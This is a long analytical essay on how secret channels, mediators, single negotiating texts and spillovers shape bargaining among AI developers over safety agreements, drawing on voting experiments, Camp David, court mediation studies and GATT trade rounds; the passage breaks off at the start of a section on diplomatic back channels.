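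Agranov and Tergiman ran two experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles, that allow the effect of talk to be compared under different voting rules. Groups of five students divided 250 tokens. The computer chose one member at random to propose a division, and all five voted on it. If the proposal failed, the budget shrank by 20 per cent and the computer chose a proposer again. In some sessions, members could first send typed messages to the whole group or to anyone in it. The 2014 experiment, with 235 students, used majority rule. *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (2018) reports the other, which had 155 students and in which a proposal needed all five votes to pass.

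In theory, a voter should accept 40 tokens under either rule, because a rejection leaves 200 to divide and each member can expect a fifth of that on average. Under majority rule the proposer needs two other votes, so it should pay two members 40 each and keep 170. Under unanimity it has to pay all four and keeps 90. Messages bind nobody and should make no difference. The last five of the 15 rounds turned out differently:

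| | Majority, no messages | Majority, messages | Unanimity, no messages | Unanimity, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's predicted share | 170 | 170 | 90 | 90 |
| Proposer's average share | 110 | 144 | 64 | 50 |
| First proposals that failed | 13% | 15% | 44% | 7% |
| Equal splits | 14% | 6% | 13% | 94% |

The average shares and equal splits are for proposals that passed at the first vote. Under majority rule, the equal splits include any division that gave everyone at least 40 tokens.

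Under majority rule, voters competed by telling the proposer how many tokens they wanted for their vote, and almost 90 per cent of these messages were private. Many asked for 50, but some would take as little as 30. Proposers usually chose the two voters who asked for the least, and those they left out asked for slightly less the next time. Voters generally kept their word, accepting 96 per cent of offers that met their stated price. Practice alone did not raise the proposer's share in a version with 30 rounds and no messages. Agranov and Tergiman also cite an experiment by Baranski and Kagel in which groups of three divided 30 dollars. Messages raised the proposer's average share from 14.60 dollars to between 17.60 and 19 dollars.

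Under unanimity, a proposer can't replace a voter who demands a lot with one who would accept less, so voters gain nothing by undercutting each other. Over 90 per cent of those who discussed the game wrote only to the whole group. In the last five rounds, 80 per cent of the conversations about the game included appeals to fairness, and 21 per cent included appeals to self-interest. When members could send messages, groups almost always agreed on 50 tokens each and lost 1 per cent of the budget to delay, compared with 15 per cent when they couldn't. By then equal division had probably become a habit, since most proposers who made proposals without discussion also split the tokens equally.

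Participants in these two experiments chose between private and public messages, so the results alone can't separate the effect of privacy from the effect of talk. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining* (Agranov and Tergiman, 2016) tested this by requiring all messages to be public in a competitive setting. Competition decreased and outcomes became more equal. Privacy therefore seems to help proposers most when they can make potential partners compete with each other.

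A safety agreement that needs every developer's signature resembles the unanimity experiment. A developer that needs only two partners out of five is closer to majority rule, and private channels would let it find the two that ask for least. If it wants a lenient standard, those may be the companies that care least about safety. The comparison is limited because the students had equal positions and knew exactly what was at stake, so an equal split was an obvious solution. Developers differ in size and know their own costs better than each other's, and it isn't clear what an equal division of safety work would be.

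### Costs and safeguards

A developer can make inconsistent promises in separate channels. For example, A might tell both B and C that their testers will be the first to see its next model. As long as B and C keep A's confidence, neither will notice. Agranov and Tergiman found that proposers did not lie to voters about what other voters would accept, but a student who bargains over a few dollars has less reason to lie than a company does. As a safeguard, B could ask for a clause that entitles it to any better terms A gives C, though it would still have to find out what those terms are. A facilitator could spot a contradiction, but only if the companies shared all their drafts.

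Leaks become more likely as more people learn of the talks. If each person who knows has an independent 2 per cent chance of leaking in any month, six people have about a 70 per cent chance of keeping a secret for three months, while twenty have only about 30 per cent. Keeping the group small helps, but engineers and lawyers have to check the terms before a company can carry them out. The companies can limit the damage from a leak by preparing a joint statement in advance and by describing a flaw only in general terms until they have a deal. Neither precaution stops a deliberate leak. A company may leak the talks to make it harder for its partner to withdraw, and others may not be able to tell which side was responsible.

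Exclusion is harder to avoid, since keeping other companies out is part of what makes the channel work. They may hear of an understanding only after its main terms are fixed. At the start, A and B can set a date for disclosure and agree to leave some clauses open for others to negotiate. But if the understanding depends on a trade between A and B, any change a third company asks for may upset it, so they will probably leave open only the clauses that matter least to them.

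Private assurances are also hard to enforce. If B breaks a promise that only A knows about, A can't complain in public without exposing the channel, so B's reputation with everyone else is safe. B's main reason to keep its word is then the channel's future value. If the channel is worth 3 units a month to B and B would immediately gain 20 by breaking the promise, B should keep the promise only if it expects the channel to last at least seven more months. The promise is therefore weakest when B has something large to gain from breaking it, such as a lead over all its rivals.

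The two companies could sign a contract, but a court won't enforce one that breaks competition law, and A would normally have to disclose at least part of it to sue. They could instead leave a copy with a third party, who could later prove what B had promised but couldn't make B comply. If they published the promise, customers, staff and governments could try to hold B to it, although they would still need some way to check what B does. Publication also brings back the audience that makes negotiators posture. A and B can reduce that problem by publishing only after they finish bargaining, and by leaving out the offers that led to the agreement.

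## What a facilitator does between sessions

When an all-party session ends in deadlock, a facilitator can meet with each party separately before the next session to look for terms that the parties would not propose in front of each other. These meetings are as private as bilateral talks, but the facilitator takes the result back to the whole group.

### One cycle of the process

A cycle starts with caucuses, in which the facilitator meets each developer alone and asks why it objects to the current draft, which clauses matter most to it and what it could accept. It is better to hold all these meetings before changing the draft, because otherwise the first developer's complaints shape the text that the others see.

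Each developer also needs to know what the facilitator may repeat. Under a strict rule, the facilitator may repeat something said in a caucus only if the developer who said it agrees. Under a looser rule, the facilitator may pass on anything the developer has not marked as confidential. The strict rule makes it safer to be candid but takes longer, since the facilitator has to keep asking for permission. A compromise is to let the facilitator use what it learns to change the draft without saying who prompted the change, but this gives little protection in a small group. If the testing period in the draft gets longer just after the facilitator meets with developer C, developer A can guess who asked for it.

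The facilitator then revises the single negotiating text and puts brackets around wording still in dispute. It asks the parties what is wrong with the draft rather than whether they accept it. Developers can criticize the draft without committing to anything, and because it belongs to none of them, they can help improve it without giving in to a rival. The facilitator asks for a yes or no only when it can't improve the text further.

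Some disputes involve only two parties. For example, A may want to publish the results of its tests on B's model, and B may object. The facilitator can bring A and B together without the others, but any text they agree on should stay in brackets until the others have read it. If they still disagree, the facilitator can suggest terms, ask each for a private answer, and announce a deal only if both say yes. A developer that says no never learns whether its rival said yes, so saying yes is fairly safe.

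At the next full session, the facilitator explains the changes and the parties respond in front of each other. They need this meeting even if they have all agreed in private, because private acceptances do not create the common knowledge that an assurance game requires. The parties may also discover at the session that someone has made inconsistent promises. If disputes remain, the cycle begins again. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice worked similarly.

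### The single text at Camp David

In September 1978 the US president, Jimmy Carter, brought Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, to Camp David, a secluded retreat in Maryland. Within days Sadat and Begin had quarrelled and stopped speaking. According to DocsTeach's *Handwritten Working Notes of President Carter*, Carter then worked out proposals with each leader in turn. He had chosen the site hoping for "more effective control over the flow of information", according to a set of reading notes, *"Getting Control" at Camp David*.

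At Camp David, the Americans wrote the drafts. The Office of the Historian's *Constructing Frameworks for Peace* lists one that Harold Saunders, an assistant secretary of state, prepared on 9 September. Carter drafted terms for the Sinai, the Egyptian peninsula that Israel had occupied since 1967, and the Jewish Virtual Library's *Camp David Negotiations* reproduces his draft with the deletions. He first wrote that Israeli forces would withdraw behind an interim line between six and nine months after a peace treaty, then changed the six to three. He left the line's exact position to "mutual agreement", so the Israeli and Egyptian leaders could accept the withdrawal before they agreed where the line would run. He also struck out a promise of diplomatic, economic and cultural relations, but it was restored in the text that the leaders signed. Because these were all edits to an American paper,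 neither leader had to withdraw a proposal of his own.

Private meetings also let Sadat be more flexible than his delegation. He allowed his officials to argue for hard-line positions but took his critical positions to Carter himself, according to the Center for Israel Education's *September 11, 1978*. Talks on single points continued until the last day, 17 September, when Carter spent half an hour with two Israeli negotiators on the wording of an American letter, according to the Office of the Historian's *57. Editorial Note*. Begin and Sadat then signed two frameworks, one for a treaty between their countries, which followed in 1979, and one for a wider peace. Roger Fisher, who took part in the drafting, later used Camp David as an example in his negotiation manual, according to LitCharts' study guide *Getting to Yes*.

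Camp David shows how a single negotiating text works, but it is weak evidence that a facilitator without power could have achieved the same result. Carter led a superpower with influence over both countries. He also needed a success at home, where his approval rating had fallen to 40 per cent by August. The surviving evidence comes largely from the American side, and for one meeting the Office of the Historian found only a handwritten note by the US ambassador to Israel. Caucuses among developers would probably leave similarly incomplete records.

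### Finding a hidden overlap

Suppose three developers are negotiating over how long each must test a model before release. Developer A would accept 20 to 45 days, B would accept 30 to 60 and C would accept 40 to 90. A and B want the shortest period they can get and C wants the longest, so in open session A proposes 20 days, B proposes 30 and C proposes 90. None of these figures is acceptable to all three, so they see no possible deal. A facilitator who knows the true ranges can see that all three would accept anything from 40 to 45 days, and might propose the midpoint, 42.5.

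However, if the developers know that the facilitator will choose the midpoint, each has a reason to misreport. If A says that its maximum is 41 days instead of 45, the apparent overlap is 40 to 41, and the facilitator proposes 40.5, which saves A two days. B, which would accept up to 60, can get the same result by claiming a maximum of 41. If C instead raises its stated minimum from 40 to 44, the proposal becomes 44.5. But if A says 41 and C says 44, the overlap disappears and the facilitator reports that no deal is possible.

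A better procedure can't remove this problem entirely. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under certain conditions, no procedure can guarantee a deal whenever one would benefit both sides. Their theorem applies to a buyer and a seller who each know only their own limit and can't be sure a deal is possible. Both can walk away, and no outsider puts in money. A and C fit this description if each extra day harms A as much as the day before, and benefits C as much as the day before. A is then like a buyer who would pay at most 45, and C like a seller who wants at least 40.

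Suppose A's maximum and C's minimum are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 60 days. A deal is then possible half the time. In the example, A's true maximum is 45 and C's true minimum is 40. Under the standard solution to the midpoint procedure, A would state 42.5 and C about 44, so they would miss the deal. Overall, they would reach agreement only 28 per cent of the time. They would lose only the less valuable deals, where the true limits overlap by less than 7.5 days, so they would still get 84 per cent of the total possible gain. No other procedure has a higher average gain under these assumptions.

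The conditions of the theorem also suggest two remedies. If earlier tests had shown everyone that 42 days was acceptable to both A and C, the facilitator could propose 42 without asking for their limits. An outsider could also make agreement more attractive. For example, a government could offer faster approval of data centres to companies that sign. A facilitator who can only ask questions and carry messages can use neither remedy unless someone else provides it.

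### What a go-between adds

No procedure is perfect, so a facilitator should be judged against what the parties could achieve by talking directly. Jennifer Brown and Ian Ayres argued in *Economic Rationales for Mediation* (1994) that a mediator adds value by controlling the flow of private information. The mediator can end the talks if the parties' private reports show they have nothing to gain, and can pass on a deliberately vague version of what a party has said. For instance, the mediator might tell A that C would accept "something over a month". A would learn that a deal is worth pursuing but not how far it could push C.

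A facilitator's vagueness can encourage honesty as well as being tactful. Goltsman and colleagues (2009) analysed a mediator between an informed party and a decision-maker, and found that the best rules for relaying messages always add noise. The informed party can be more honest if the decision-maker will not learn exactly what it said.

A facilitator could not force developers to accept a proposal. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) studies when a mediator without that power improves on direct talks between two countries that might go to war. In the model, each country is either strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A strong country would rather fight a weak one than accept an equal division, so a weak country has a reason to claim to be strong.

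The same model can describe two developers who are bargaining over benefits worth 100 units. If talks break down, they race and 20 units are lost. A developer is strong if it is secretly close to a major advance, which has a probability of 40 per cent. In a race, developers of equal strength get 40 each, while a strong one gets 60 against a weak one's 20. The formulas of Hörner and colleagues then give the following plan for the facilitator:

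| What the developers report in private | What the facilitator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 in favour of the strong one three times out of four, and 50–50 otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 with probability 37.5 per cent, and otherwise ends the talks |

A strong developer that receives a 50–50 proposal can't tell whether its rival is strong or weak. Under this plan the two are equally likely, so refusing would bring it 60 against a weak rival or 40 against a strong one. That averages 50, so it may as well accept. In direct talks, it would have heard its rival admit to being weak and would insist on 60.

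When two developers both claim to be strong, the facilitator sometimes ends the talks, because otherwise weak developers would always claim to be strong. The facilitator also sometimes gives a strong developer only 50 against a weak one. This makes pretending to be strong less profitable, so the facilitator does not have to end talks as often. The overall risk of breakdown is 10 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent in direct talks and at least 40 per cent if the developers exchange no information. In this example, most of the reduction comes from talking, and the facilitator adds a little more. Even an arbitrator who could impose terms would not get the risk below 10 per cent.

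Mediation keeps its advantage over direct talks only if the facilitator keeps the reports confidential and is willing to end talks that it could still save. If the developers think it will always try for a deal, a weak developer can safely claim to be strong, and mediation may be no better than talking directly. Hörner and colleagues compared mediation mainly with simple forms of direct talks, although mediation kept its advantage when they also checked longer exchanges.

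A facilitator's value also depends on what the parties are hiding. Hörner and colleagues note that work by Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for a go-between when each side is uncertain only about the other's costs of fighting. The testing-period example is closer to this case, because A's limit of 45 days may depend only on A's own losses from delay. If so, fully rational developers might find the overlap just as well without a facilitator. A facilitator could still help real negotiators, who have to avoid backing down in public and need someone to write the draft. The theoretical case for a facilitator is stronger when a developer hides how far ahead it is, because its lead affects what its rival would get if they raced.

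Evidence from international conflicts gives more support to the idea that facilitators help by discovering limits. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* combined a model with a quantitative analysis and found that mediation aimed at gaps in information was highly effective, more so than other kinds of intervention, including coercion. But mediators choose which conflicts to enter, which may explain some of the difference.

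### Caucuses in court mediation

The most detailed field evidence on caucuses comes from Maryland's courts. For the Administrative Office of the Courts' *What Works in District Court Day of Trial Mediation* (2016), researchers observed 116 mediations and settlement conferences with 269 participants, in Baltimore and three counties. They recorded what the mediators and participants did and how much of each session took place in caucus. The cases, including small claims and landlord-tenant disputes, were due for trial the same day.

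Participants filled in questionnaires before and after the sessions. The researchers telephoned them about four months later, reaching 114, and checked the court records after a year. When comparing cases, they adjusted for differences such as whether anyone had called the police and how the participants behaved.

In the study, participants who spent a larger share of the session in caucus were more likely to say that the mediator had controlled the outcome, pressured them and kept issues from coming out. They were less satisfied and felt more powerless. In later interviews, they showed less consideration for the other side and less belief that talking to that side could make a difference. Their cases were also more likely to return to court for enforcement within a year. The study's estimate implies that the odds of a return were about 1.8 times as high for each additional 10 percentage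 points of the session spent in caucus.

The parties reached an agreement in 49 per cent of cases, and caucus time had no statistically significant effect on whether they did. The estimated effect was negative but too imprecise to rule out a benefit. The only mediator strategy associated with more agreements was asking participants for solutions, summarising their suggestions and checking how each might work. Cases were also less likely to return to court when mediators did more of this. When mediators offered more of their own opinions and solutions, participants were less satisfied months later. A facilitator who drafts a single text should therefore probably build it from the parties' own suggestions.

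These associations do not prove that caucuses caused the poor results. Mediators decided when to use caucuses, and may have used them in cases that were harder in ways the researchers could not measure. Caucuses took up only 8 per cent of a session on average, so the findings may depend on a fairly small number of sessions with long caucuses. A second Maryland study followed 135 child custody cases with 270 participants, according to the Maryland Judiciary. The Resolution Systems Institute, which works on court mediation, reported that more use of caucuses was associated with poorer outcomes in both studies. Both came from the same research programme, so they could share its weaknesses. Wissler (2018), presenting a task force's review of research on mediators' methods, called for more observation and random assignment.

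Mediation itself does not seem to be the problem. *What Difference Does ADR Make?* (Charkoudian, Eisenberg and Walter) compared Maryland small claims that went through mediation or settlement conferences with others that went straight to trial. Cases that settled without a trial were less likely to return to court for enforcement.

A negotiation among AI developers would differ greatly from these cases. The average Maryland session lasted 54 minutes, and only 7 per cent of participants had a lawyer with them. A company would send professional negotiators, who could study a draft for weeks and might not mind if a facilitator seemed controlling. The parties in court were also unlikely to be hiding anything like a lead in research, so the Maryland results do not test the benefit that Hörner and colleagues predicted.

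The finding on enforcement is more relevant, because voluntary safety commitments depend largely on companies' willingness to carry them out. People who settle through a go-between may feel less bound by the result because they have not heard each other's reasons, although the study did not test this explanation. If the explanation is right, developers should use caucuses to disclose limits and weaknesses but explain their reasons to each other in person.

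*Inside the Caucus* (Klerman and Klerman, 2015) analyses disputes that are a little closer to those between companies, using a mediator's notes on more than 400 employment cases, such as claims of discrimination or wrongful dismissal. One person mediated all of them, so the data can't separate the effect of the method from that person's skill.

### Who could facilitate

No facilitator is known to have run this kind of cycle among frontier developers. The main candidates have different weaknesses:

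| Candidate | Neutrality | Technical knowledge | Power to keep secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Answers to its members, so outsiders may distrust it | High, through members' own experts | Can promise confidentiality by contract, but its staff work closely with the members |
| Government body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute | Has no product to sell, but may favour its own country's companies | High if it already tests models | Can use official secrecy, but may have to answer to ministers, courts or requests for public records |
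| Independent non-profit | Can be neutral between companies, but may have donors or firm views on AI | Varies, and it may have to hire engineers | Can promise confidentiality by contract, but a court may still order disclosure |

The industry body has an advantage in providing a facilitator for talks about how to run a technical test. It would be a poor choice for talks that include non-members such as xAI and the Chinese developers, who might see its facilitator as working for their rivals.

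A government's power can both help and hinder it as a facilitator. The White House could bring six companies together to sign its accord, but a company may hesitate to admit a weakness to officials who could later regulate it. The AI Security Institute says it does not seek to mandate requirements, which may reassure developers but can't bind a future government. Hörner and colleagues note that single states provide fewer than a third of the mediators even in international crises.

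An independent non-profit may be the easiest facilitator for all sides to accept, but it needs enough technical knowledge to recognise an excuse. If C says that a test can't take less than 40 days, the facilitator has to judge whether that is true. It could ask outside engineers about the test without telling them any company's limit. It would also need funding that does not depend on reaching a deal, since Hörner and colleagues' plan works only if the facilitator is willing to walk away. A government that wants an announcement before an election, or an industry body that has to show its members results, would find it hard to do that.

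*Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* found that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones, but Hörner and colleagues point out that some bias can help when a mediator has information of its own to pass on. A developer may be more willing to believe that its rival will not give way if it hears this from a facilitator who wanted the developer to get better terms.

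The parties also have to decide what the facilitator may write down. Maryland's court mediators work under a court rule on confidentiality, but developers using a private facilitator might have only a contract, which would not stop a competition authority from demanding the notes. A facilitator who keeps no notes has less to hand over, but will have only memory to rely on if two developers later disagree about what they promised in private.

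## How a deal between two developers affects the others

A deal that developers A and B reach in private affects developer C, which had no say in it. If A and B agree to test their models for longer, C benefits from a lower risk of accidents and may pick up customers who won't wait. A gain or loss to a party outside an agreement is called a spillover. Spillovers help determine whether a two-party deal can grow to cover the other developers.

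Segal's *Contracting with Externalities* (1999) gives a general model in which one organiser offers separate deals to several parties, and each party's payoff depends on everyone's deals. A party signs only if that leaves it at least as well off as refusing while everyone else signs. If outsiders gain from the deals, refusing is attractive, so the organiser has to offer more for each signature and tends to do too little business for the good of the group. If outsiders lose, the organiser can offer less and tends to do too much. Developers bargain on more equal terms than this, but any developer that tries to recruit the others faces the same problem.

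### When outsiders gain

In another example with invented numbers, three developers are deciding whether to adopt a testing standard. Each adoption costs the adopter 5 and gives all three developers a benefit of 3 each. If only two adopt, each of them also loses 1 in sales to the third. So if A and B adopt without C, they each get 6 − 5 − 1 = 0, and C gets 6 + 2 = 8. If all three adopt, each gets 9 − 5 = 4. The group does best when everyone adopts, with a total of 12 instead of 8, but C would give up 4 by joining. A and B gain nothing from a deal between themselves, so they have little reason to make one.

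A could try to pay the others to adopt, as Segal's organiser does. B and C would each want at least 4, because either could refuse and get 8 while the other two developers adopted. A would therefore have to pay 8 for an outcome worth only 4 to it, so it makes no offer and the three developers miss a total gain of 12.

Segal's solution is an offer that takes effect only if everyone accepts it. A pact can include a clause that makes its entry into force conditional in the same way. C then gets 4 from joining and 0 from refusing, so it joins without payment. The duties should also lapse if a signatory later stops testing. Otherwise C could sign, wait for the pact to take effect, and then quit to get its 8.

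C must still believe that A and B won't go ahead without it. That was doubtful in the earlier example of six developers, where five could profit without the sixth. Here the lost sales leave A and B with 0 from a deal without C, so they lose nothing by walking away. Commercial pressure therefore makes the three-party deal easier to reach by making the two-party deal unattractive.

However, the clause gives every party a veto. Segal's organiser avoids bargaining by making a final offer, but in real talks C could use its veto to hold out for a lighter version of the standard.

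Segal also doubted that such offers would work in large groups, where a single signature could go missing by accident. If each party has an independent 2 per cent chance of accidentally missing the deadline, a pact that needs every signature fails about 11 per cent of the time with six parties and 28 per cent with sixteen. Requiring only fourteen of the sixteen almost removes that risk, but then any one company's signature decides the outcome only about 3 per cent of the time, so a company that expects the pact to take effect anyway can stay out and still benefit. With only about half a dozen frontier developers, requiring every signature is still practical, and a second signing date would deal with most accidents.

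### When outsiders lose

One case in Segal's model is a seller that asks each customer to promise not to buy from a rival. Each promise makes the rival less likely to enter the market, which hurts the customers who haven't signed. All the customers may end up signing for little in return, although they would be better off if none did.

A safety certificate could have the same effect. Suppose a certificate costs each developer 1 and does nothing for safety, but buyers prefer certified models. If only A and B have it, they take 3 units of sales from C, so each gains 0.5 after paying for the certificate and C loses 3. C then gets certified to win its sales back, and all three are 1 worse off than when they started. None of them will drop the certificate alone. A deal may therefore spread quickly through an industry because each company would do worse by refusing it, so its popularity is weak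 evidence that it makes anyone safer.

Privacy creates a further problem when one signer's deal reduces the value of another's. In an example adapted from Segal, a supplier sells an ingredient to two rival manufacturers, and the price of the finished product is 12 minus the number of units they make. The three companies together earn the most, 36, if each manufacturer makes 3 units. But once the first has agreed to buy 3 units, the supplier and the second can earn 2.25 more by raising the second's order to 4.5. The extra units lower the price, which costs the first manufacturer 4.5. If the first manufacturer can't see the second's contract, it will expect this and pay less. Each manufacturer ends up making 4 units, and the three companies' combined earnings fall to 32. A developer could create the same problem by offering early access to its models to B and then privately to C, if B values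 that access partly because C doesn't have it.

However, Segal found that when deals benefit others, private offers can bring the group closer to its best outcome if outsiders gain more than signers do. An organiser that makes public offers holds back to make refusing look less attractive, but one that makes private offers can't influence the others' expectations this way. In the testing example without the lost sales, privacy makes no difference, because an adopter's testing is worth 3 to every company whether or not it has signed. Moving the same separate offers into an all-party session would not persuade C to join unless the offers were also made to depend on each other.

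Segal measures only the total gain of the parties who can sign. A pact that maximizes the total gain of three developers may still be bad for their customers, for example if it keeps prices high.

### Benefits that members can withhold

Some benefits are excludable, meaning that members can keep them from outsiders. Suppose each member of an information exchange gains 3 from every other member and pays 1 to take part. Each company then earns 2 in a pair or 5 in a trio, while an outsider gets nothing. If A and B have formed a pair, C wants to join, and they want to admit it because each would gain another 3. Segal's model supports the general point that an organiser has no reason to limit a deal if it can exclude companies that don't contribute and its offers are public.

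The following table compares the two examples and adds a pact that admits developers to the exchange only if they adopt the testing standard:

| | Testing standard | Information exchange | Both tied together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members: each member gets | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two members: the outsider gets | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Three members: each member gets | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Tying the exchange to the standard gives C 9 if it accepts the standard and 8 if it refuses, so it accepts. But A and B have to keep C out of the exchange if it refuses, which would lower each of their payoffs by 3, so C may expect them to give in. They could make exclusion more credible by writing it into the exchange's rules and requiring both members' consent to change them.

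Two-party deals can therefore grow when outsiders can be kept from sharing the benefits, and stall when they can't. Most safety measures have some benefits of each kind. If A and B exchange information about attacks and prevent an accident, C benefits without joining. In the example, C would still join as long as this benefit was worth less than 5 to it.

The members may be less willing to admit C than the example suggests. A and B compete with C, and knowing about a flaw that C hasn't found may help them win customers. If this advantage is worth more than 3 to each of them, they will keep C out even though C wants to join.

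### Opening the deal to others

With open accession, A and B publish the conditions for joining, and any developer that meets them can join without negotiating a new deal. This suits the information exchange, provided that a competitor doesn't decide who qualifies. It would not help the testing standard, because C could join at any time and would still prefer its 8. If A and B require a test that only their own engineers can run cheaply, the expense will keep other developers out even though the pact is formally open.

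Another method is an equal-treatment clause. In a narrow version, A promises B any better terms it gives C, while in a broad version, A must grant every member whatever it grants to one. Either way, A gives up more with each concession. Suppose A loses 2 by giving C access to a model and gains 3 in return. If A has to give the same access to four other companies, it loses 10 for the same gain of 3 and will probably refuse. A can reduce the loss by extending the terms only to companies that give the same in return, which lets it again exclude other companies from the benefit.

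A conditional commitment is better suited to duties such as testing. Developers could use both methods in the same agreement, leaving the information exchange open for others to join and bringing the testing standard into force only when agreed conditions are met. They would then get some benefit from the exchange even if the standard never took effect.

### Pairs that bargained for everyone

International trade talks offer the most detailed evidence on extending two-party deals to other parties. The members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), negotiated tariff cuts mostly in pairs. Under the most-favoured-nation rule, each cut then applied to imports from every member.

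*Multilateral Trade Bargaining* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2015) uses declassified records to study the GATT round held in Torquay, England, in 1950 and 1951. Thirty-nine countries took part, three of them as a bloc, and 588 of the 666 possible pairs began talks. The countries circulated their initial requests to everyone, but each pair kept its later offers secret until its talks had succeeded or failed. All the countries then learned the result and could adjust their own agreements in response.

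The United States negotiated with 24 partners and reached agreement with 15. It made an average of only 2.6 offers to each partner that received any. Some pairs seem to have waited to see how other talks turned out. The United States and Denmark, for instance, exchanged offers in November 1950, left them unchanged, and agreed at the end of March.

On its own, an equal-treatment rule should encourage countries to wait while others make concessions in return for tariff cuts that benefit everyone. But GATT members also expected reciprocity, meaning that a country's concessions should roughly match what it got back. In the theory that Bagwell and colleagues use, the two rules together can protect countries outside a deal. Suppose the United States lowers its tariff on a French product. Other countries that export the product there gain too. When France lowers a tariff in return, its buyers compete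 for American goods, which hurts other importers of those goods. If the exchange is balanced, the two effects cancel out, world prices stay the same, and third countries neither gain nor lose. Bagwell and Staiger's *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism and the Rules of GATT* similarly found that these rules protect countries outside a negotiation from opportunistic two-party deals.

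The Torquay records fit this account in one respect. Bagwell and colleagues found no evidence that free-riding was a major problem in the American negotiations, the only ones they studied. If it had been, American offers should have failed more often for products with many small foreign suppliers, since each supplier could have left the bargaining to the others.

They also found that pairs of countries relied on deals made by other pairs. The United States' talks with Britain broke down midway through the round, and its talks with Australia and New Zealand failed too. If every other pair had balanced its own exchange, these failures should not have affected them. Yet afterwards the United States was more likely to offer its remaining partners tariff cuts on products for which it had been offering cuts to those three countries. It seems that the remaining partners had expected to benefit from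 those cuts without negotiating for them, and that the United States had to offer them the cuts directly once the talks failed.

Evidence that the partners also withdrew offers is weaker. Outstanding offers to the United States fell from 2,282 to 1,856 after the breakdown if France is excluded, but rose slightly, from 2,333 to 2,396, if it is included. One reason to treat France separately is that it had threatened to reopen many of its earlier concessions and may have abandoned that strategy late in the round. The finding about American offers holds with or without France.

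In the published version of the study, Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2020) concluded that countries' freedom to balance their concessions across the whole group, instead of with each partner, was important to GATT's success. Suppose A wants something from B, B wants something from C, and C wants something from A. They can make a balanced trade only if all three take part. Developers could have the same problem if one has a testing method, another has information about attacks and the third has spare engineers. But a group that relies on such links is more fragile, because if talks between A and B fail, C may need to renegotiate with both. A facilitator should therefore tell C quickly.

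*Quantitative Analysis of Multiparty Tariff Negotiations* (Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu, 2021) estimated a model of a later round, the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994. It found that under equal treatment countries cut tariffs too little, because others would benefit without making cuts in return, and that the round achieved only about a fifth of a possible 0.34 per cent rise in world income. But without equal treatment, pairs would have cut tariffs too far at the expense of outsiders, and world income would have fallen by 0.02 per cent. Dropping the rule would still have looked attractive to each pair that considered only its own deal. The strongest countries would have gained most from dropping it, and the weakest would have lost most.

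These figures come from a simulation that leaves out domestic politics and everything in the round except tariffs. For developers, the direction of the result matters more than its size. An equal-treatment clause can be worth having even if it discourages some deals, because some of those deals may hurt companies that aren't part of them.

The comparison with tariffs does not hold for safety obligations. In trade, a balanced exchange can protect outsiders because one effect helps them and the other hurts them. In the testing example, C gains both from safer models and from extra sales, so it would still have a reason to stay out however A and B balanced their exchange.

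### Complaints about the Green Room

Trade negotiators have also used small meetings to draft texts for the whole membership. Before the WTO's 1999 conference in Seattle, its director-general called a series of what became known as Green Room meetings to work on a declaration for ministers from 135 countries. *Developing Countries Decry WTO's Secretive Talks* (Khor, 1999) reports that only developed countries and a few selected developing countries could attend. One ambassador complained that the WTO did not even tell the others what the participants were discussing, and Panama's ambassador called it "the old club style system", as reported in Scoop's *Mike Moore in Hot Water Over WTO Negotiations*. Eleven countries wrote in an objection that "efficiency may suffer" but "arbitrary exclusion is not an option", according to Khor.

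The complaints continued in Seattle. *Developing Countries Assail WTO "Dictatorship"* (Aslam, 1999) reported a delegate's joke that the only transparency was in the men's room, where the toilets had no partitions. The conference broke down, and according to *New Faces in the Green Room* (Patel, 2007), this made the exclusion of developing countries a central political problem for the trade system. Exclusion may not have caused the breakdown, since ministers also disagreed about farm policy and much else. Many of the detailed complaints come from advocates for the excluded countries, who had reason to stress the secrecy. At the WTO's 2022 conference, civil-society groups again said that Green Room meetings had produced texts biased towards rich countries, according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the WTO.

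The pairs at Torquay were even smaller than the Green Room meetings, and their offers were also secret. But their results gave outsiders lower tariffs without requiring anything from them, and outsiders could adjust their own deals once they knew the terms. A declaration for all members, by contrast, can impose duties on countries that had no part in drafting it. Like the pairs at Torquay, two AI developers can extend a benefit, such as a warning about a new attack, to the rest of the industry without asking first. If the two want other companies to take on a duty to test, they should share the draft while there is still time to change it. Otherwise they may face the kind of objection that Cohere made to the talks on a standards body.

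## Secret channels beside formal talks in diplomacy

Diplomats sometimes hold secret talks on a dispute while formal negotiations on it continue elsewhere. These cases allow a rough comparison of the two formats because the conflict and the top leaders are the same in both. In *Back-Channel Negotiation*, Wanis-St. John (2006) studied talks between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) and argued that secrecy helps leaders reach a first agreement but can make that agreement harder to carry out. He uses "back channel" to mean secret talks that leaders on both sides have authorised.

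### Reaching a deal and keeping it

According to Wanis-St. John, leaders who consider negotiating with an enemy don't know what they will have to concede just to start talking, since meeting an enemy in public can look like recognising it. They also don't know what the other side would accept, whether the talks will succeed, or what "spoilers" (groups at home or abroad that want to prevent a deal) will do. A back channel reduces all these uncertainties while it stays secret. Its negotiators also tend to be closer to the leader than ordinary diplomats are, so they have more freedom to depart from official positions.

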